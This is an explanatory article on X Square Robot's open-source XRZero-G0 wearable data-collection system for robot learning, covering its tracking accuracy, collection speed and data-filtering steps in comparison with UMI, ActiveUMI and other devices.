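# XRZero-G0: X Square Robot's open-source system for collecting robot training data without a robot

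## The shortage of robot training data and what X Square Robot released

XRZero-G0 is an open-source system for recording robot training data without a robot. A person wearing a virtual-reality headset and holding a sensor-equipped gripper in each hand does an everyday task, such as folding a towel. Engineers then use the recording to train a two-armed robot. The Shenzhen company X Square Robot described the system in a paper dated 15 April 2026. On 10 June X Square Robot (2026) announced the open release of the code, the hardware designs and a dataset of more than 2,000 hours.

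The system has drawn attention mostly for two claims. Wang, Pu and colleagues (2026) report in *XRZero-G0* that a training set with ten robot-free recordings for every real-robot one works about as well as a set recorded entirely on a real robot. They also say that this cuts the cost of acquiring the data by a factor of twenty.

### How a robot learns from demonstrations

The unit of training data is the episode, one recorded attempt at a task from start to finish. An episode contains video from one or more cameras, each gripper's position, rotation and opening recorded many times a second, and often a written instruction. Engineers use episodes to train a neural network to predict the demonstrator's next movement from the images at a given moment. The training procedure compares the predicted movement with the one the demonstrator made and adjusts the network to reduce the difference. After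 enough training on enough episodes, the result is a policy, a model that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. The policy runs in a loop on the robot. It produces a short stretch of movement from the current images, the arm carries it out, and the policy then receives new images.

Researchers call this behaviour cloning. A policy trained this way learns only from its episodes. If every cup in them stood on a white laboratory table, the robot may not act sensibly when a cup is on a black one.

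Many developers now build vision-language-action models, or VLAs, by taking a network already trained on large amounts of images and text and training it further to output robot actions. The earlier training helps the model recognise things, because it already links the word "towel" to pictures of towels. But the model still needs other data to learn movements, and those movements have to suit the robot's embodiment, meaning its particular body, including its arms, joints, cameras and grippers. A reach that is easy for one arm may exceed a joint limit on another.

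### Why teleoperation is slow

The usual way to record episodes is teleoperation. A person steers a real robot with a VR controller, a 3D mouse or a pair of small "leader" arms whose motion the robot copies, while the robot's cameras and sensors record. The great advantage of this method is that the robot has physically carried out every action in the data, and every image shows the scene in which the policy will later work (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026, *PyRUA-DataFarm*).

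But each recording takes a lot of equipment and labour. According to *HumanScale* (Ma, Bi and colleagues, 2026), collection requires a robot, a steering rig, a trained operator for the full session, a staged scene and continuing maintenance, and even the low-cost ALOHA platform costs about $20,000 a station. Someone also has to put the objects back after every attempt. *Zetta-RSR* (2026) reports that two operators spent four eight-hour days collecting 600 demonstrations. Those 64 person-hours, which included preparation, resets and breaks, produced 24 hours of recordings.

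Public robot datasets are small for the effort that went into them. Ma and colleagues report that 50 people worked over twelve months to collect DROID, a teleoperated dataset of 350 hours from 564 scenes, or seven hours per person. A fleet of 100 robots produced the 2,976 hours of AgiBot World. By the most generous count, all public robot data adds up to about 20,000 hours. A single collection of first-person video, from cameras on the heads of 14,228 factory workers, has five times that. But video of bare hands contains no measured gripper movements, so software has to estimate them.

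Zhang and colleagues, whose project replaces the teleoperator with a coding agent and a simulator, cite a quote of $117 for an hour of teleoperated data in China, and put the labour alone at $290 in North America. At the Chinese rate, 2,000 hours would cost $234,000, which is not a large sum for a well-funded robotics company, so price alone probably doesn't explain the shortage. Varied data is harder to get, because a crew that wants to record in thirty kitchens by teleoperation has to carry a robot into each one. When Ma and colleagues compared two-hour samples of robot data and first-person human video, the robot movements stayed within the compact region that an arm can reach from a fixed workstation, and the same few interactions recurred.

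### Leaving the robot out

In 2024, a group from Stanford, Columbia and the Toyota Research Institute published a way around this in *Universal Manipulation Interface* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2024). They built a 3D-printed gripper that a person holds and closes with a trigger, with a GoPro camera as its only sensor. It weighs 780 grams. The gripper's parts cost $73, and the camera and its accessories cost $298. Earlier groups had also recorded data with hand-held grippers, but had achieved little beyond simple grasping and slow pick-and-place.

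The design, known as UMI, makes the human recording look like a robot recording. The same fingers and camera go on the robot's wrist in the same position, so the policy receives almost the same images in use as in training. Software works out the gripper's 6-DoF pose (its position along three axes and its rotation about three) from the video and the camera's motion sensor. It uses visual SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping), which builds a map of the surroundings from the video and locates the camera within it. UMI expresses each movement relative to the gripper's current pose, so the data contain no coordinates tied to a particular robot's base, and the policy can in principle go on any arm with a compatible gripper. Chi and colleagues tested a policy for setting an espresso cup on a saucer on two makes of arm. It succeeded in 20 of 20 attempts on one and 18 of 20 on the other, where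 joint limits caused both failures.

Collection was also faster with the gripper. On the cup task, a person recorded more than three times as many demonstrations in fifteen minutes with the gripper as when steering a robot with a 3D mouse. On a task of tossing objects into bins, teleoperation produced no successful demonstrations in that time.

In the most telling experiment, three people took the grippers to 30 homes, offices, restaurants and outdoor spots and recorded 1,400 demonstrations of the cup task in 12 person-hours. The resulting policy succeeded in 43 of 60 attempts at two locations it had no data from, a café table and a black water fountain. A policy trained only on 305 laboratory episodes failed every time at those locations, and the robot did not even move towards the cup. The laboratory set was smaller as well as less varied, so its size may explain part of the difference.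 But those 305 episodes had been enough for a perfect score inside the laboratory, which suggests that the policy failed elsewhere because its data lacked variety.

### Interfaces, quality and ratios

Many groups have since built on UMI. Wang and colleagues see three weaknesses in this line of work, which their paper's subtitle lists as "Interfaces, Quality and Ratios".

"Interfaces" refers mostly to tracking. Visual SLAM relies on visible features, so its estimate of the gripper's position drifts in front of a blank surface or in a changing scene, and the policy then trains on movements nobody made. Chi and colleagues had acknowledged this problem, giving a room with pure white walls as an example. Even in good conditions, they measured an average error of 6.1 millimetres for each gripper and 10.1 millimetres in the position of one gripper relative to the other. Wang and colleagues add that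 drift makes long unbroken recordings impractical and that the hand-held devices tire their users. They use a commercial VR headset for tracking instead. Their comparison table includes another VR-based kit, ActiveUMI from 2025, with an accuracy of about 4 millimetres. They claim 4 millimetres or better for XRZero-G0.

Under "Quality", Wang and colleagues complain that data usually goes from the gripper into training without a proper inspection. A person's arm can make movements that no robot arm could follow, and fast hand movements blur the video. These faults go unnoticed until a policy trained on the data performs badly, and by then it is hard to tell which recordings caused the problem. The complaint is too broad to describe the whole field. Chi and colleagues already discarded demonstrations that a given robot's joints could not reproduce, and Wang and colleagues themselves credit exUMI,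 another successor, with making all of its data usable. They propose a longer series of checks that ends with a real robot repeating a sample of the recorded movements.

The remaining question is how much robot-free and real-robot data to use. Robot-free episodes are cheap and varied, but a person holding a gripper cannot demonstrate the friction in a robot's joints or the delay in its motors. Real-robot data, here recorded by teleoperation, contains both but is expensive. Combining the two seems sensible, but Wang and colleagues argue that nobody had systematically worked out the proportion. Robot-free data saves little if training still takes as many real-robot episodes as before, but if a few dozen are enough, a laboratory with one robot can train useful policies.

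Outside research gives some support to the general idea. Ma and colleagues trained one model on 5,000 hours of first-person human video and another on 5,000 hours of robot data, then gave both the same further training on 1,500 real-robot demonstrations. The model that started with human video had a 24% lower error in predicting robot actions. This makes it plausible that human data can provide much of the training, with a modest amount of robot data added. However, human video is a different kind of data from gripper recordings, and Ma and colleagues were not looking for the smallest amount of robot data needed.

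### The company

X Square Robot was founded in December 2023. It develops policies, builds the robots that run them and makes its own equipment for collecting data. In April 2026 its founder and chief executive, Wang Qian, announced a funding round led by Xiaomi's investment arm, according to China Daily's *X Square Robot raises series B financing* (2026). Alibaba, ByteDance and Meituan had already invested. Yicai's *China's Embodied AI Financing Jumps Five Times to Nearly USD14 Billion* (2026) describes X Square Robot as the only Chinese company in the field backed by all four. On 1 July X Square Robot (2026) put its valuation at more than $2.8 billion. In August, Gasgoo's *X Square Robot Reportedly Files Confidentially for a Hong Kong IPO* (2026) covered reports that the company had filed for a stock-market listing. The company had not publicly responded to them at the time.

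XRZero-G0 came at the end of a fortnight of open releases. On 28 May X Square Robot (2026) released WALL-OSS-0.5, a four-billion-parameter VLA trained on recordings from more than 20 embodiments. The company reports that the model completed over 80% of attempts on four of 17 real-robot tasks without further training on them. A day later it released WALL-WM, a "world action model" that learns to predict both how a scene will change and what the robot should do. X Square Robot (2026) organised WALL-WM's training around physical events, such as making contact or lifting, instead of fixed-length clips.

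An earlier model in the same family, Wall-OSS, is one of three policies in the XRZero-G0 experiments. The other two, π0 and π0.5, come from the American company Physical Intelligence. All the success rates that Wang and colleagues single out in the body text of the experiments are for Wall-OSS.

The company also sells equipment. On 2 July, three weeks after the open release, X Square Robot (2026) launched a product line for data collection called QUANXTA Zero. One of its three devices, the "Zero-G0", has the same headset, two grippers and backpack as the system in the paper. The launch text repeats figures from the paper, including that up to 85% of the collected data is usable. In September, the company introduced TwinDEX, a matched pair of three-fingered devices, one of which is worn to record data (X Square Robot, *TwinDEX Introduces a Scalable Path from Robot-Free Data Collection*, 2026).

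A favourable result for robot-free data is good for X Square Robot's sales as well as its reputation, though that doesn't make the published numbers wrong. Giving the system away is consistent with this commercial interest. The reporter for the Chinese technology site Leiphone reasoned in *国内首个！具身数采「黑箱」正式开源，具身数据昂贵的时代结束了* that the company will have a lasting advantage over competitors once universities and small teams produce data in bulk with its tools.

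Nearly all the evidence on XRZero-G0 comes from the April paper, whose authors all list X Square Robot as their affiliation. The press has added little. Leiphone's reporter went through the paper but did not try the system. The resulting article is very enthusiastic, and the second half of its headline means "the era of expensive embodied data is over". Most of the other coverage restates the June announcement. The Robot Report's *Inside XRZero-G0, a new 2,000-hour open dataset for robotics research* (2026) does so with the claims attributed to the company, as does Help Net Security's *X Square Robot open sources its robot-free data collection framework*. Both articles repeat the announcement's mistaken claim that the system reduces the amount of real-robot data a developer needs by a factor of twenty. In the paper, the factor of twenty is a difference in cost.

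## The wearable device and how fast it collects data

To record with XRZero-G0, a person wears a commercial VR headset (the PICO 4) and a backpack with a small computer in it, and holds a mechanical gripper in each hand. An adjustable colour camera on the headset films the scene from about eye level, and a camera on each wrist films the gripper at work. Each gripper also has one of the headset's hand controllers rigidly attached to it. The headset already tracks its controllers, so the system can get each gripper's 6-DoF pose without extra tracking equipment.

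The layout resembles that of *ActiveUMI* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2025), which a group from Shanghai University, Stanford and the appliance maker Midea published half a year earlier. *ActiveUMI* describes a kit with Meta's Quest 3S headset, grippers mounted on its controllers, a fisheye camera on each wrist and a computer on the wearer's back. The main difference is the grippers. Zeng and colleagues attach a copy of whatever gripper the target robot has, which a small motor opens and closes. Wang and colleagues designed their own hand-operated grippers and use the same designs on their robots.

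### Why the camera views have to match

A policy learns which movement goes with which picture, so the robot's cameras should give it the same kind of picture as the wearer's. If the robot's wrist camera sat five centimetres further back than the one on the hand-held gripper, a cup between the fingers would look smaller, and the policy might produce the movement for a cup further away.

The wrist view is fairly easy to match, as UMI had shown. The head view is harder because people lean in and turn to look at things, while the top camera on many robots stays still. Zeng and colleagues tested how much this matters by training the π0 policy for three camera set-ups and running each one ten times on each of five two-armed tasks. The robot succeeded in 26% of attempts with wrist cameras alone and 42% with a fixed camera above the table. The third set-up had a camera on an extra robot arm, which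 the policy moved as the wearers had moved their heads, and it reached 70%. In a new environment, the three figures were 6%, 16% and 56%. Zeng and colleagues suspect that part of the gain arises because a policy with a movable camera can compensate for the wearers' head movements, while a policy with a fixed camera has to treat them as noise.

XRZero-G0 also records three views, but Wang and colleagues don't describe a movable head camera on their robots. They regard changes in the wearer's height and viewpoint as useful variety in the training data. They may be right about height, but ActiveUMI's results suggest that a robot with a fixed camera does worse on tasks where looking around an obstacle would help.

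The head view also covers what the wrist cameras miss. In *A Head Camera Is (Almost) All You Need*, Shin, Liu and Molybog (2026) trained policies to pick up a block and drop it in a bin, and tested each from the same 25 starting positions. The best policy with a head camera succeeded 20 times, and one with a wrist camera succeeded 15 times. With so few attempts, that gap could be chance. The failures are more informative. In 12 of 21 failures, the policies with a wrist view dropped the block while the camera pointed away from the bin, whereas the head camera kept both the gripper and the bin in view.

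### Two grippers for two kinds of work

XRZero-G0 comes with two gripper designs. The H-shaped gripper closes when the wearer presses it, and Wang and colleagues intend it for quick grasps of larger objects. The G-shaped gripper follows the wearer's fingers and is for fine work. They publish no test comparing the two.

Some outside evidence suggests that a finger-driven gripper helps with small objects. In *YUBI*, a project of Japan's AI Robot Association and Toyota, Ohkawa, Arima and colleagues (2026) built a gripper with one jaw that follows the thumb and another that follows the index and middle fingers. They compared it with the original UMI gripper, which has a pistol grip and a trigger, by asking ten people who had used neither to move hexagonal nuts from a table to a tray. On the larger nuts, people succeeded at least 94% of the time with either device. On the smallest, an M3 nut,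 they succeeded about three times as often with the finger-driven gripper. Ohkawa and colleagues attribute this to the distance between the operator's fingers and the point where a pistol-grip gripper pinches, which makes it harder to feel the object. The H gripper isn't a pistol grip, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

The distance between the two grippers also has to suit the robot. A person's hands and a robot's arms don't naturally start the same distance apart, and in a two-handed task such as folding a towel, that distance is part of the action. Wang and colleagues calibrate the distance between the wearer's grippers to match that between the robot's arms, but they don't describe how. In ActiveUMI, the wearer places both controllers in a docking stand that holds them in a known position, then presses a button to reset the coordinates to that position. The stand can go anywhere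 in the workspace, and a controller vibrates when it comes within three centimetres of the zero point. Matching the starting distance doesn't guarantee that the robot's joints can follow the rest of the movement, so that is checked later.

### How the grippers' positions are measured

UMI's visual SLAM software uses the wrist camera's video to calculate how the camera moves. It picks out distinctive points in one frame, such as the corner of a book, looks for them in the next, and works out the camera's movement from how they have shifted. It also adds newly visible points to a map as it goes. Because each position is calculated from earlier ones, small errors accumulate and the calculated path drifts from the true one. The software can remove much of this drift when the camera returns to a place already on the map.

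A blank tabletop has few points for the software to match. A changing scene is also a problem because the calculation treats the surroundings as stationary. If a towel fills the wrist camera's view and the gripper drags it sideways, the points on the towel move with the camera, and the software may calculate that the gripper has hardly moved. Fast movements also blur the points.

Chi and colleagues used the camera's motion sensor to keep tracking the camera through short stretches of blur or blank surface. The sensor also supplies the scale, since video from a single camera can't distinguish a small movement near an object from a large one further away. In each new place, the user first scans the scene for about a minute to build a map, and the software locates later recordings within it. Chi and colleagues also changed the software to keep updating the map during a demonstration, as the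 person moves things around.

The PICO 4 uses inside-out tracking, meaning the cameras are on the headset and face outwards, so the room needs no equipment. Wang and colleagues don't explain the method further, but it usually works as it does on the Quest headsets used in ActiveUMI and YUBI. Each controller carries a pattern of infrared lights, which the headset's cameras detect. The software calculates the controller's distance and orientation from the pattern's apparent size and shape. The lights look the same in front of a white wall as in front of a bookshelf, so this part of the calculation doesn't depend on the scene. A motion sensor inside the controller adds information about fast movements.

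This approach seems to waste fewer recordings. Ohkawa and colleagues found that a Quest headset produced a position for nearly every frame, with fewer gaps than UMI-style SLAM. *Tacinf* (2026), a paper on a hand-held device with touch sensors, cites the makers of an earlier one, ViTaMIn-B, who got a higher proportion of valid demonstrations with Quest controllers than with UMI's SLAM in a weight-placing task.

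A second advantage, for two-handed work, is that the headset measures both controllers from the same place. A small error in its estimate of its own position shifts both grippers' recorded positions together, so the distance between them stays right. UMI works out each gripper's path separately and compares the two through the shared map. Some policies depend heavily on this distance. When Chi and colleagues withheld the relative position of the two grippers from a policy for folding a sweater, its successes fell from 14 to 6 in 20 attempts, mostly because the two arms no longer gripped the hem at the same moment.

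But inside-out tracking can fail too. The headset cannot measure a controller that is out of its view, for instance when the wearer reaches into a cupboard or one gripper hides the other. The motion sensor can bridge a short gap, but its errors grow quickly. The headset also uses SLAM to locate itself in the room. Banaszczyk, Łysakowski and colleagues (2024) report in *How Accurate is the Positioning in VR?* that headsets of this type struggle with repetitive textures, rapid motion and blocked views, as SLAM does elsewhere. Drift is less likely with a camera on the head than with one on the wrist, because the head moves less and the camera usually sees more of the room. Wang and colleagues promise uninterrupted recording "regardless of environmental constraints", which no camera-based tracker can deliver.

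Banaszczyk and colleagues measured how accurately two Meta headsets track their own position. They put each headset on a mannequin's head at the end of an industrial robot arm, which repeated head movements recorded from a person playing a VR game. The typical (root-mean-square) error was between 2.3 and 5.3 millimetres over two runs, and the largest error was 13.5 millimetres. In a separate test on one of the headsets, covering two of its cameras raised the typical error from about 3 to 6 millimetres. The tests did not cover PICO headsets or the tracking of controllers. A gripper's measured position in the room includes the headset's error plus any error in locating the controller relative to the headset.

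### What small errors of timing and angle do

Even a perfect position is of little use if the software attaches it to the wrong picture. XRZero-G0 records video 30 times a second, so consecutive frames are 33 milliseconds apart. Take a hand moving towards a cup at half a metre per second, and suppose that the video runs one frame late. Between one frame and the next the hand travels

0.5 m/s × 1/30 s ≈ 0.017 m, or about 17 millimetres.

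Each picture then shows the gripper 17 millimetres farther from the cup than the position recorded with it. A policy trained on such pairs learns to move 17 millimetres too little for what it sees. The error shrinks as the hand slows down for the grasp, to about 3 millimetres at a tenth of a metre per second, so it affects careful work less than fast work.

Timing faults on the robot can also have a large effect. Chi and colleagues measured the delays in their robot's cameras, arm and gripper, and sent commands early to compensate. Without this correction, a policy for tossing objects into bins succeeded 69 times in 120 instead of 105, because the gripper let go at the wrong moment. This delay arose during use rather than in the recordings, but both kinds of delay cause a mismatch between the policy's movements and what the camera shows.

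The clocks on separate devices tend to be out of sync. UMI's users synchronise two cameras to within a sixtieth of a second by filming a changing QR code on a phone. At the speed in the example, an offset of that size still means an error of 8 millimetres. Banaszczyk and colleagues found offsets of up to 200 milliseconds between a headset and a motion-capture system. In a two-hour run, the headset's clock and the robot's drifted steadily further apart. They corrected the shorter recordings by lining up the peaks of the same movement in the data from both devices.

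The backpack computer in XRZero-G0 aligns the controllers' positions, the three videos and the written instructions before sending them to a server. Wang and colleagues call this "hardware-level synchronization" achieved by "rigorous spatiotemporal matching". The two phrases don't obviously describe the same thing, because hardware synchronisation normally means that one electrical signal triggers all the sensors at once, while matching suggests that software compares the recordings afterwards. In *HiFi-UMI* (2026), engineers at the company Simple AI, who built a competing device, interpret XRZero-G0's method as software matching. Their own device has a shared trigger wire, and they report timing offsets under 40 microseconds. A hand moving at half a metre per second travels a fiftieth of a millimetre in 40 microseconds. Wang and colleagues don't report a timing error for XRZero-G0.

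Errors of angle matter because the headset tracks the controller and not the tips of the gripper. The software gets from one to the other by adding a fixed offset, and any error in the controller's rotation swings the far end of that offset. If the tip is 15 centimetres from the tracked point, an error of one degree moves it by

150 mm × sin 1° ≈ 2.6 millimetres.

The same calculation gives 9 millimetres for the average rotation error of 3.5 degrees that Chi and colleagues measured for a single UMI gripper. Wang and colleagues tried mounting the controllers on the gripper in various positions and orientations, and chose the placement that gave the best tracking. They don't report the distance from the controller to the tip or the size of the rotation error.

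### The accuracy table

Wang and colleagues' table compares XRZero-G0 with eleven other systems and gives it the best positional accuracy, 4 millimetres. They don't say how this was measured. It could be an average or a maximum error, taken at the controller or at the gripper's tip, with the hand still or moving.

The figures for the other systems are not directly comparable either. Simple AI's engineers compiled a similar table in *HiFi-UMI* by rounding values from each system's own publication. Some of their values differ from those in the XRZero-G0 table, including the one for FastUMI, a redesign of UMI with a separate tracking camera.

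| System | Error according to Wang and colleagues | Error according to *HiFi-UMI* | How the makers measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UMI | about 10 mm | about 6 mm | Motion capture: 6.1 mm for one gripper, 10.1 mm between two |
| FastUMI | about 8 mm | about 10 mm | Neither table gives the method |
| ActiveUMI | about 4 mm | about 4 mm | Tape measure and robot playback |
| XRZero-G0 | 4 mm or better | about 4 mm | No method stated |

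The two values for UMI are probably both correct. Wang and colleagues seem to have measured the error in one gripper's position relative to the other (10 millimetres), while Simple AI's engineers seem to have measured the error of a single gripper (6 millimetres). If the 4 millimetres for XRZero-G0 refers to a single gripper, the fair comparison is with UMI's 6 millimetres. Simple AI's engineers warn that such figures only indicate orders of magnitude, because each team used a different reference and different movements.

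The 4-millimetre value for ActiveUMI is hard to trace because Zeng and colleagues don't state it in their text. They report the error as a percentage of the distance between the two grippers. To measure it, they placed the grippers at the ends of a length of tape measure, starting at one metre and going down in steps of ten centimetres. A robot then repeated the recorded positions, and they measured the distance between its grippers. The test checks the spacing of the grippers at ten distances and includes any error the robot adds, but it doesn't measure how closely the device follows a moving hand.

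Motion can make tracking much less accurate. *Inside-out Infrared Marker Tracking via Head Mounted Displays for Smart Robot Programming* (2023) reports a test of infrared marker tracking with Microsoft's HoloLens headset. The average error for a hand-held pointing device was 1.9 millimetres with everything at rest and 22.1 millimetres when both the headset and the device moved. This shows why an accuracy figure needs a description of the test, though it is not an estimate for the PICO 4, which is a different product with different tracking. Simple AI does describe the test behind its 3-millimetre figure, which is the average difference from a tracking system with fixed base stations over about two metres of accumulated head movement.

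It is also unclear how much a few millimetres matter. With the less accurate tracking, UMI's policy for placing a cup on a saucer succeeded in every laboratory trial. For folding towels and clearing desks, two of the most common tasks in the XRZero-G0 data, losing fewer recordings probably helps more than reducing the tracking error from 6 millimetres to 4. The extra accuracy would be more important for inserting a plug.

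In the same table, Wang and colleagues rate each system from one to three stars for collection efficiency, portability and transfer between robots. XRZero-G0 gets three stars in every category, and no other system gets three in any. UMI gets one star for efficiency. The researchers are rating their own system against its competitors and state no criteria, so the ratings are not useful as evidence.

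### How fast people can record

Wang and colleagues timed tasks at three levels of difficulty and compared XRZero-G0 with teleoperation by leader arms. A simple task took an average of 35 seconds with leader arms and 15 with XRZero-G0, a medium one 75 and 40, and a hard one 120 and 70. That makes XRZero-G0 2.33, 1.88 and 1.71 times as fast. They also tested VR teleoperation, which they report was slower than XRZero-G0, but they give no times for it in the text.

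Their explanation is plausible. With leader arms, the operator has to translate each intended movement into the joints of a machine built differently from a human arm. With VR controllers, the operator's hands move freely but can't feel the object. Someone holding a real gripper can feel when it has closed on a cup, and can walk around the table if the angle is awkward.

Wang and colleagues give few details of the experiment, however. They don't say how many people took part, how many times each person did a task, or how much practice they had had with either method. They also don't name the tasks, explain what made a task hard, report how much the times varied, or say whether failed attempts counted. If the operators used XRZero-G0 every day and the leader arms rarely, practice could account for part of the difference.

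Ohkawa and colleagues' speed test is an example of what such a report could contain. Ten newcomers did five tasks with bare hands, with the UMI gripper and with the YUBI gripper, five times each. The order varied from person to person so that practice didn't favour one device. YUBI was between 1.37 and 4.19 times as fast as UMI, depending on the task, which suggests that the choice of tasks can change the result considerably.

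Collecting data about twice as fast as teleoperation is plausible, given other groups' comparisons. Zeng and colleagues timed people packing a rope into a box and folding a shirt. These tasks took 3.27 and 2.63 times as long with VR teleoperation as with bare hands, and 2.06 and 1.49 times as long with ActiveUMI, so ActiveUMI was about 1.6 and 1.8 times as fast as teleoperation. Shin and colleagues had one person collect data, who recorded between 2.0 and 3.1 demonstrations a minute with their glove and 1.6 by teleoperation, making the glove 1.3 to 1.9 times as fast. UMI's threefold advantage was over a 3D mouse, which is an awkward way to steer an arm.

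XRZero-G0 also reached a peak of 93.2 episodes an hour, or one every 39 seconds, in a dedicated test on everyday tasks. Wang and colleagues give no average. The peak is reasonably consistent with the times for individual tasks. Medium tasks take 40 seconds each, which would come to 90 an hour even without pauses, so the fastest session must have involved something easier. If it used simple tasks, which take 15 seconds, about 24 seconds would be left between episodes to put the objects back and get ready. Resetting would then take longer than the task itself, and a better gripper would do little to shorten the reset.

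Hourly rates are a poor way to compare systems because tasks differ in length. Shin and colleagues collected 1.6 demonstrations a minute by teleoperation, or 96 an hour, which is slightly more than XRZero-G0's record, but their task of moving one block to a bin takes only about 14 seconds even with a robot. It is better to compare speeds on the same task, where XRZero-G0 roughly doubles the speed. That can account for only a small part of the twentyfold cost saving that Wang and colleagues claim. The rest would have to come from equipment, development and upkeep.

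### The backpack's weight and the QUANXTA Zero line

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the weight of the computer on the wearer's back "still limits ultra-long-duration collection sessions", and they plan to build lighter circuit boards. They also write that the design minimises fatigue, but they don't report the weight of the backpack or the grippers, the length of a normal session, or any measurement of fatigue. This makes it hard to estimate a day's output from the peak hourly rate.

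Wearing the headset is also a burden. Ohkawa and colleagues cite Meta's safety guidance, which limits continuous wear to about 30 minutes, and estimate that a UMI-style gripper with a VR controller attached weighs more than 900 grams. Their gripper weighs 319 grams with its controller, and their operators don't wear the headset on their heads. At a desk, it tracks the controllers from a fixed frame, and for work around the house, the operator wears it on the chest. Using 44 such desks and 363 operators, they collected 54,560 hours of data in six months of round-the-clock work. The fixed frame allows less freedom of movement than a worn device, and most of YUBI's data comes from tabletops.

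X Square Robot has also moved away from the backpack. Its QUANXTA Zero line includes the Zero-G0, which is the backpack version, and the Zero-E0, which has six cameras and records only the wearer's first-person view. The flagship Zero-G1 consists of a headband and two grippers, with a battery the wearer can swap during the day.

The Zero-G1 has no VR headset either. It uses visual-inertial odometry, which estimates movement from camera images and a motion sensor. This method is closely related to visual SLAM, which the April paper presents as the weak point of earlier devices. It isn't necessarily a step backwards, since Simple AI's device also relies on head-mounted cameras and a motion sensor, and locates the hands by printed markers visible to those cameras. X Square Robot gives no positional accuracy for the Zero-G1 in its launch text, but it claims that the sensors are synchronised to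 within a millisecond. That would limit the timing error in the earlier example to half a millimetre.

X Square Robot says the Zero-G1 collects nearly 100 demonstrations an hour and is 2.33 times as fast as conventional teleoperation. Wang and colleagues reported the same 2.33 figure for simple tasks in the April paper, using the headset and backpack. The company doesn't say whether it repeated the test with the new device.

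## How recordings are checked before training

A 40-second recording of someone folding a towel, made at 30 frames a second, contains 1,200 images from each of the three cameras, along with the path of both grippers. Wang and colleagues put recordings like this through four steps before training. Software first removes bad images, then tests whether a robot could make the same movements. A real robot then repeats a random sample of the recordings that pass. The last step cuts long recordings into labelled pieces.

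### Blurred and motionless frames

The software scores the quality of each image and discards badly blurred frames. Wang and colleagues attribute the blur to people moving faster than robots usually can, so this filter should also catch some movements that would be too fast for the robot. It can't do so reliably, because blur also depends on the light. A fast movement can look sharp in bright sunlight because the exposure is short.

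Deleting frames also leaves gaps. Suppose the hand is moving at half a metre per second and the software removes five frames in a row. The frames on either side of the gap are six intervals apart, and between them the gripper has moved

0.5 m/s × 6/30 s = 0.1 m.

If the training software treats those two frames as consecutive, the policy learns to jump ten centimetres in a thirtieth of a second. Wang and colleagues don't say how they handle such gaps.

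If the wearer stands still for three seconds before starting, the recording begins with 90 nearly identical images, each paired with no movement. A policy trained on many of these may stay still when it sees the starting scene, then stay still again because the next image looks the same. To prevent this, the software keeps only some of the frames in which the recorded position hardly changes.

This filtering could also thin out useful frames. A hand often stops while the fingers close on the towel, and the policy most needs to learn that moment. Wang and colleagues mention only position, and a filter based on position alone would treat the grasp as idle time.

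This step doesn't catch a sharp image paired with the wrong position, or a badly folded towel. Simple AI's device, described in *HiFi-UMI*, catches some faults earlier by giving spoken warnings during recording when the picture is too dark or blurred, or when the hands move too fast or leave the head cameras' view. The wearer can then correct the problem immediately.

### Testing the path with inverse kinematics

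The recording contains the gripper's path, but a robot moves by turning its joints, so software has to calculate which joint angles would put the robot's gripper at each recorded pose. This calculation, called inverse kinematics (IK), uses a standard file that lists the length of each robot part and the range of each joint.

A flat arm with two links shows how a pose can fail. Let the upper arm and the forearm each be 0.3 metres long, with the shoulder fixed in place. If the elbow bends by an angle θ away from straight, the distance d between the shoulder and the hand follows from

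d² = 0.3² + 0.3² + 2 × 0.3 × 0.3 × cos θ = 0.18 × (1 + cos θ).

For a target 0.5 metres away, cos θ is about 0.39, which gives two solutions, with the elbow bent about 67° in either direction. If the joint stops at 60° each way, the arm cannot bring its hand closer than 0.52 metres to its shoulder, so the software rejects the target even though it is well within the arm's length. A person, whose elbow bends much further, would reach the same spot without noticing any difficulty.

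At 0.6 metres the arm is completely straight. This is a singularity, a position in which small turns of the joints can't move the hand in some direction, here directly towards or away from the shoulder. Near this position, the elbow has to turn much further to move the hand the same distance in that direction. Pulling the hand in from 0.51 to 0.50 metres takes 3.5° of extra bend at the elbow, while pulling it in from 0.60 to 0.59 takes 21°. Even at a gentle 10 centimetres per second, the second movement requires the elbow to turn at an average of 210° per second.

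A target at 0.65 metres is out of reach. The formula would require cos θ to be 1.35, and a cosine can't exceed 1.

Real robot arms usually have six or seven joints and have to match the gripper's rotation as well as its position, but poses fail for the same reasons. A robot with two arms can also hit itself. If the wearer passes one hand over the other while folding the towel, the robot's forearms could collide even when its grippers are well apart, because its elbows may stick out differently from the wearer's. The recording doesn't include elbow positions, but once the software has calculated the joint angles, it can work out where every part of the robot would be and check whether any of them would collide.

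Wang and colleagues' software removes segments that break a joint limit, reach a singularity or risk a self-collision. They don't mention a test of joint speed, although robot description files normally include speed limits. Without one, a quick wrist movement can pass the checks at every pose and still be too fast for the motors. *FeasibleCap*, by Yin, Li and colleagues at Tsinghua University (2026), accepts a pose only if an IK solution exists, every joint stays below its maximum speed and the arm doesn't hit itself.

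The listed checks also don't cover the robot's surroundings. Its elbow could hit the table or a cupboard door during a movement that is safe for its own body. The result also depends on where the software assumes the robot is standing. For example, the target at 0.65 metres comes within reach if the shoulder moves ten centimetres closer. Chi and colleagues noted that their filter requires the location of the robot's base. This matters more for XRZero-G0, because its wearers can walk around, but Wang and colleagues don't explain where they place the robot.

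A robot that balances on legs may be unable to carry out a path that passes all of these tests, because a movement within every joint's range can still make it unstable. *HuG* (2026), a project on grasping with humanoids, therefore adds a physics simulation with the robot's actual control software.

Developers also differ in how much data they discard. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial-UMI-Dream*, discard a whole episode if a single frame exceeds the robot's limits. They also discard any episode in which the speed, acceleration or jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) exceeds the 99th percentile for the dataset. Removing only the bad segments, as Wang and colleagues do, keeps more data. But if the gripper picks up the towel during a removed segment, the recording skips from the approach to a towel already in the air.

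Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA*, use scores instead of a simple pass or fail. They give each recording from a hand-held gripper up to 100 points for smoothness, for the distance between the robot's own parts, and for how closely a simulated robot follows the path. Each score reflects the worst moment in the recording. They then multiply the three as fractions, so a recording with 90 points on each gets

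0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73, or 73 points,

and one with a zero anywhere gets nothing. This lets them accept more recordings when training a general model for many robots and fewer when adapting it to a particular one.

### Repeating a sample on a real robot

Wang and colleagues pick recordings at random from each category of task and play them back on the two-armed robot the data is for. The robot repeats the recorded movement without reacting to what it sees. If it completes the task, they count the recording as valid.

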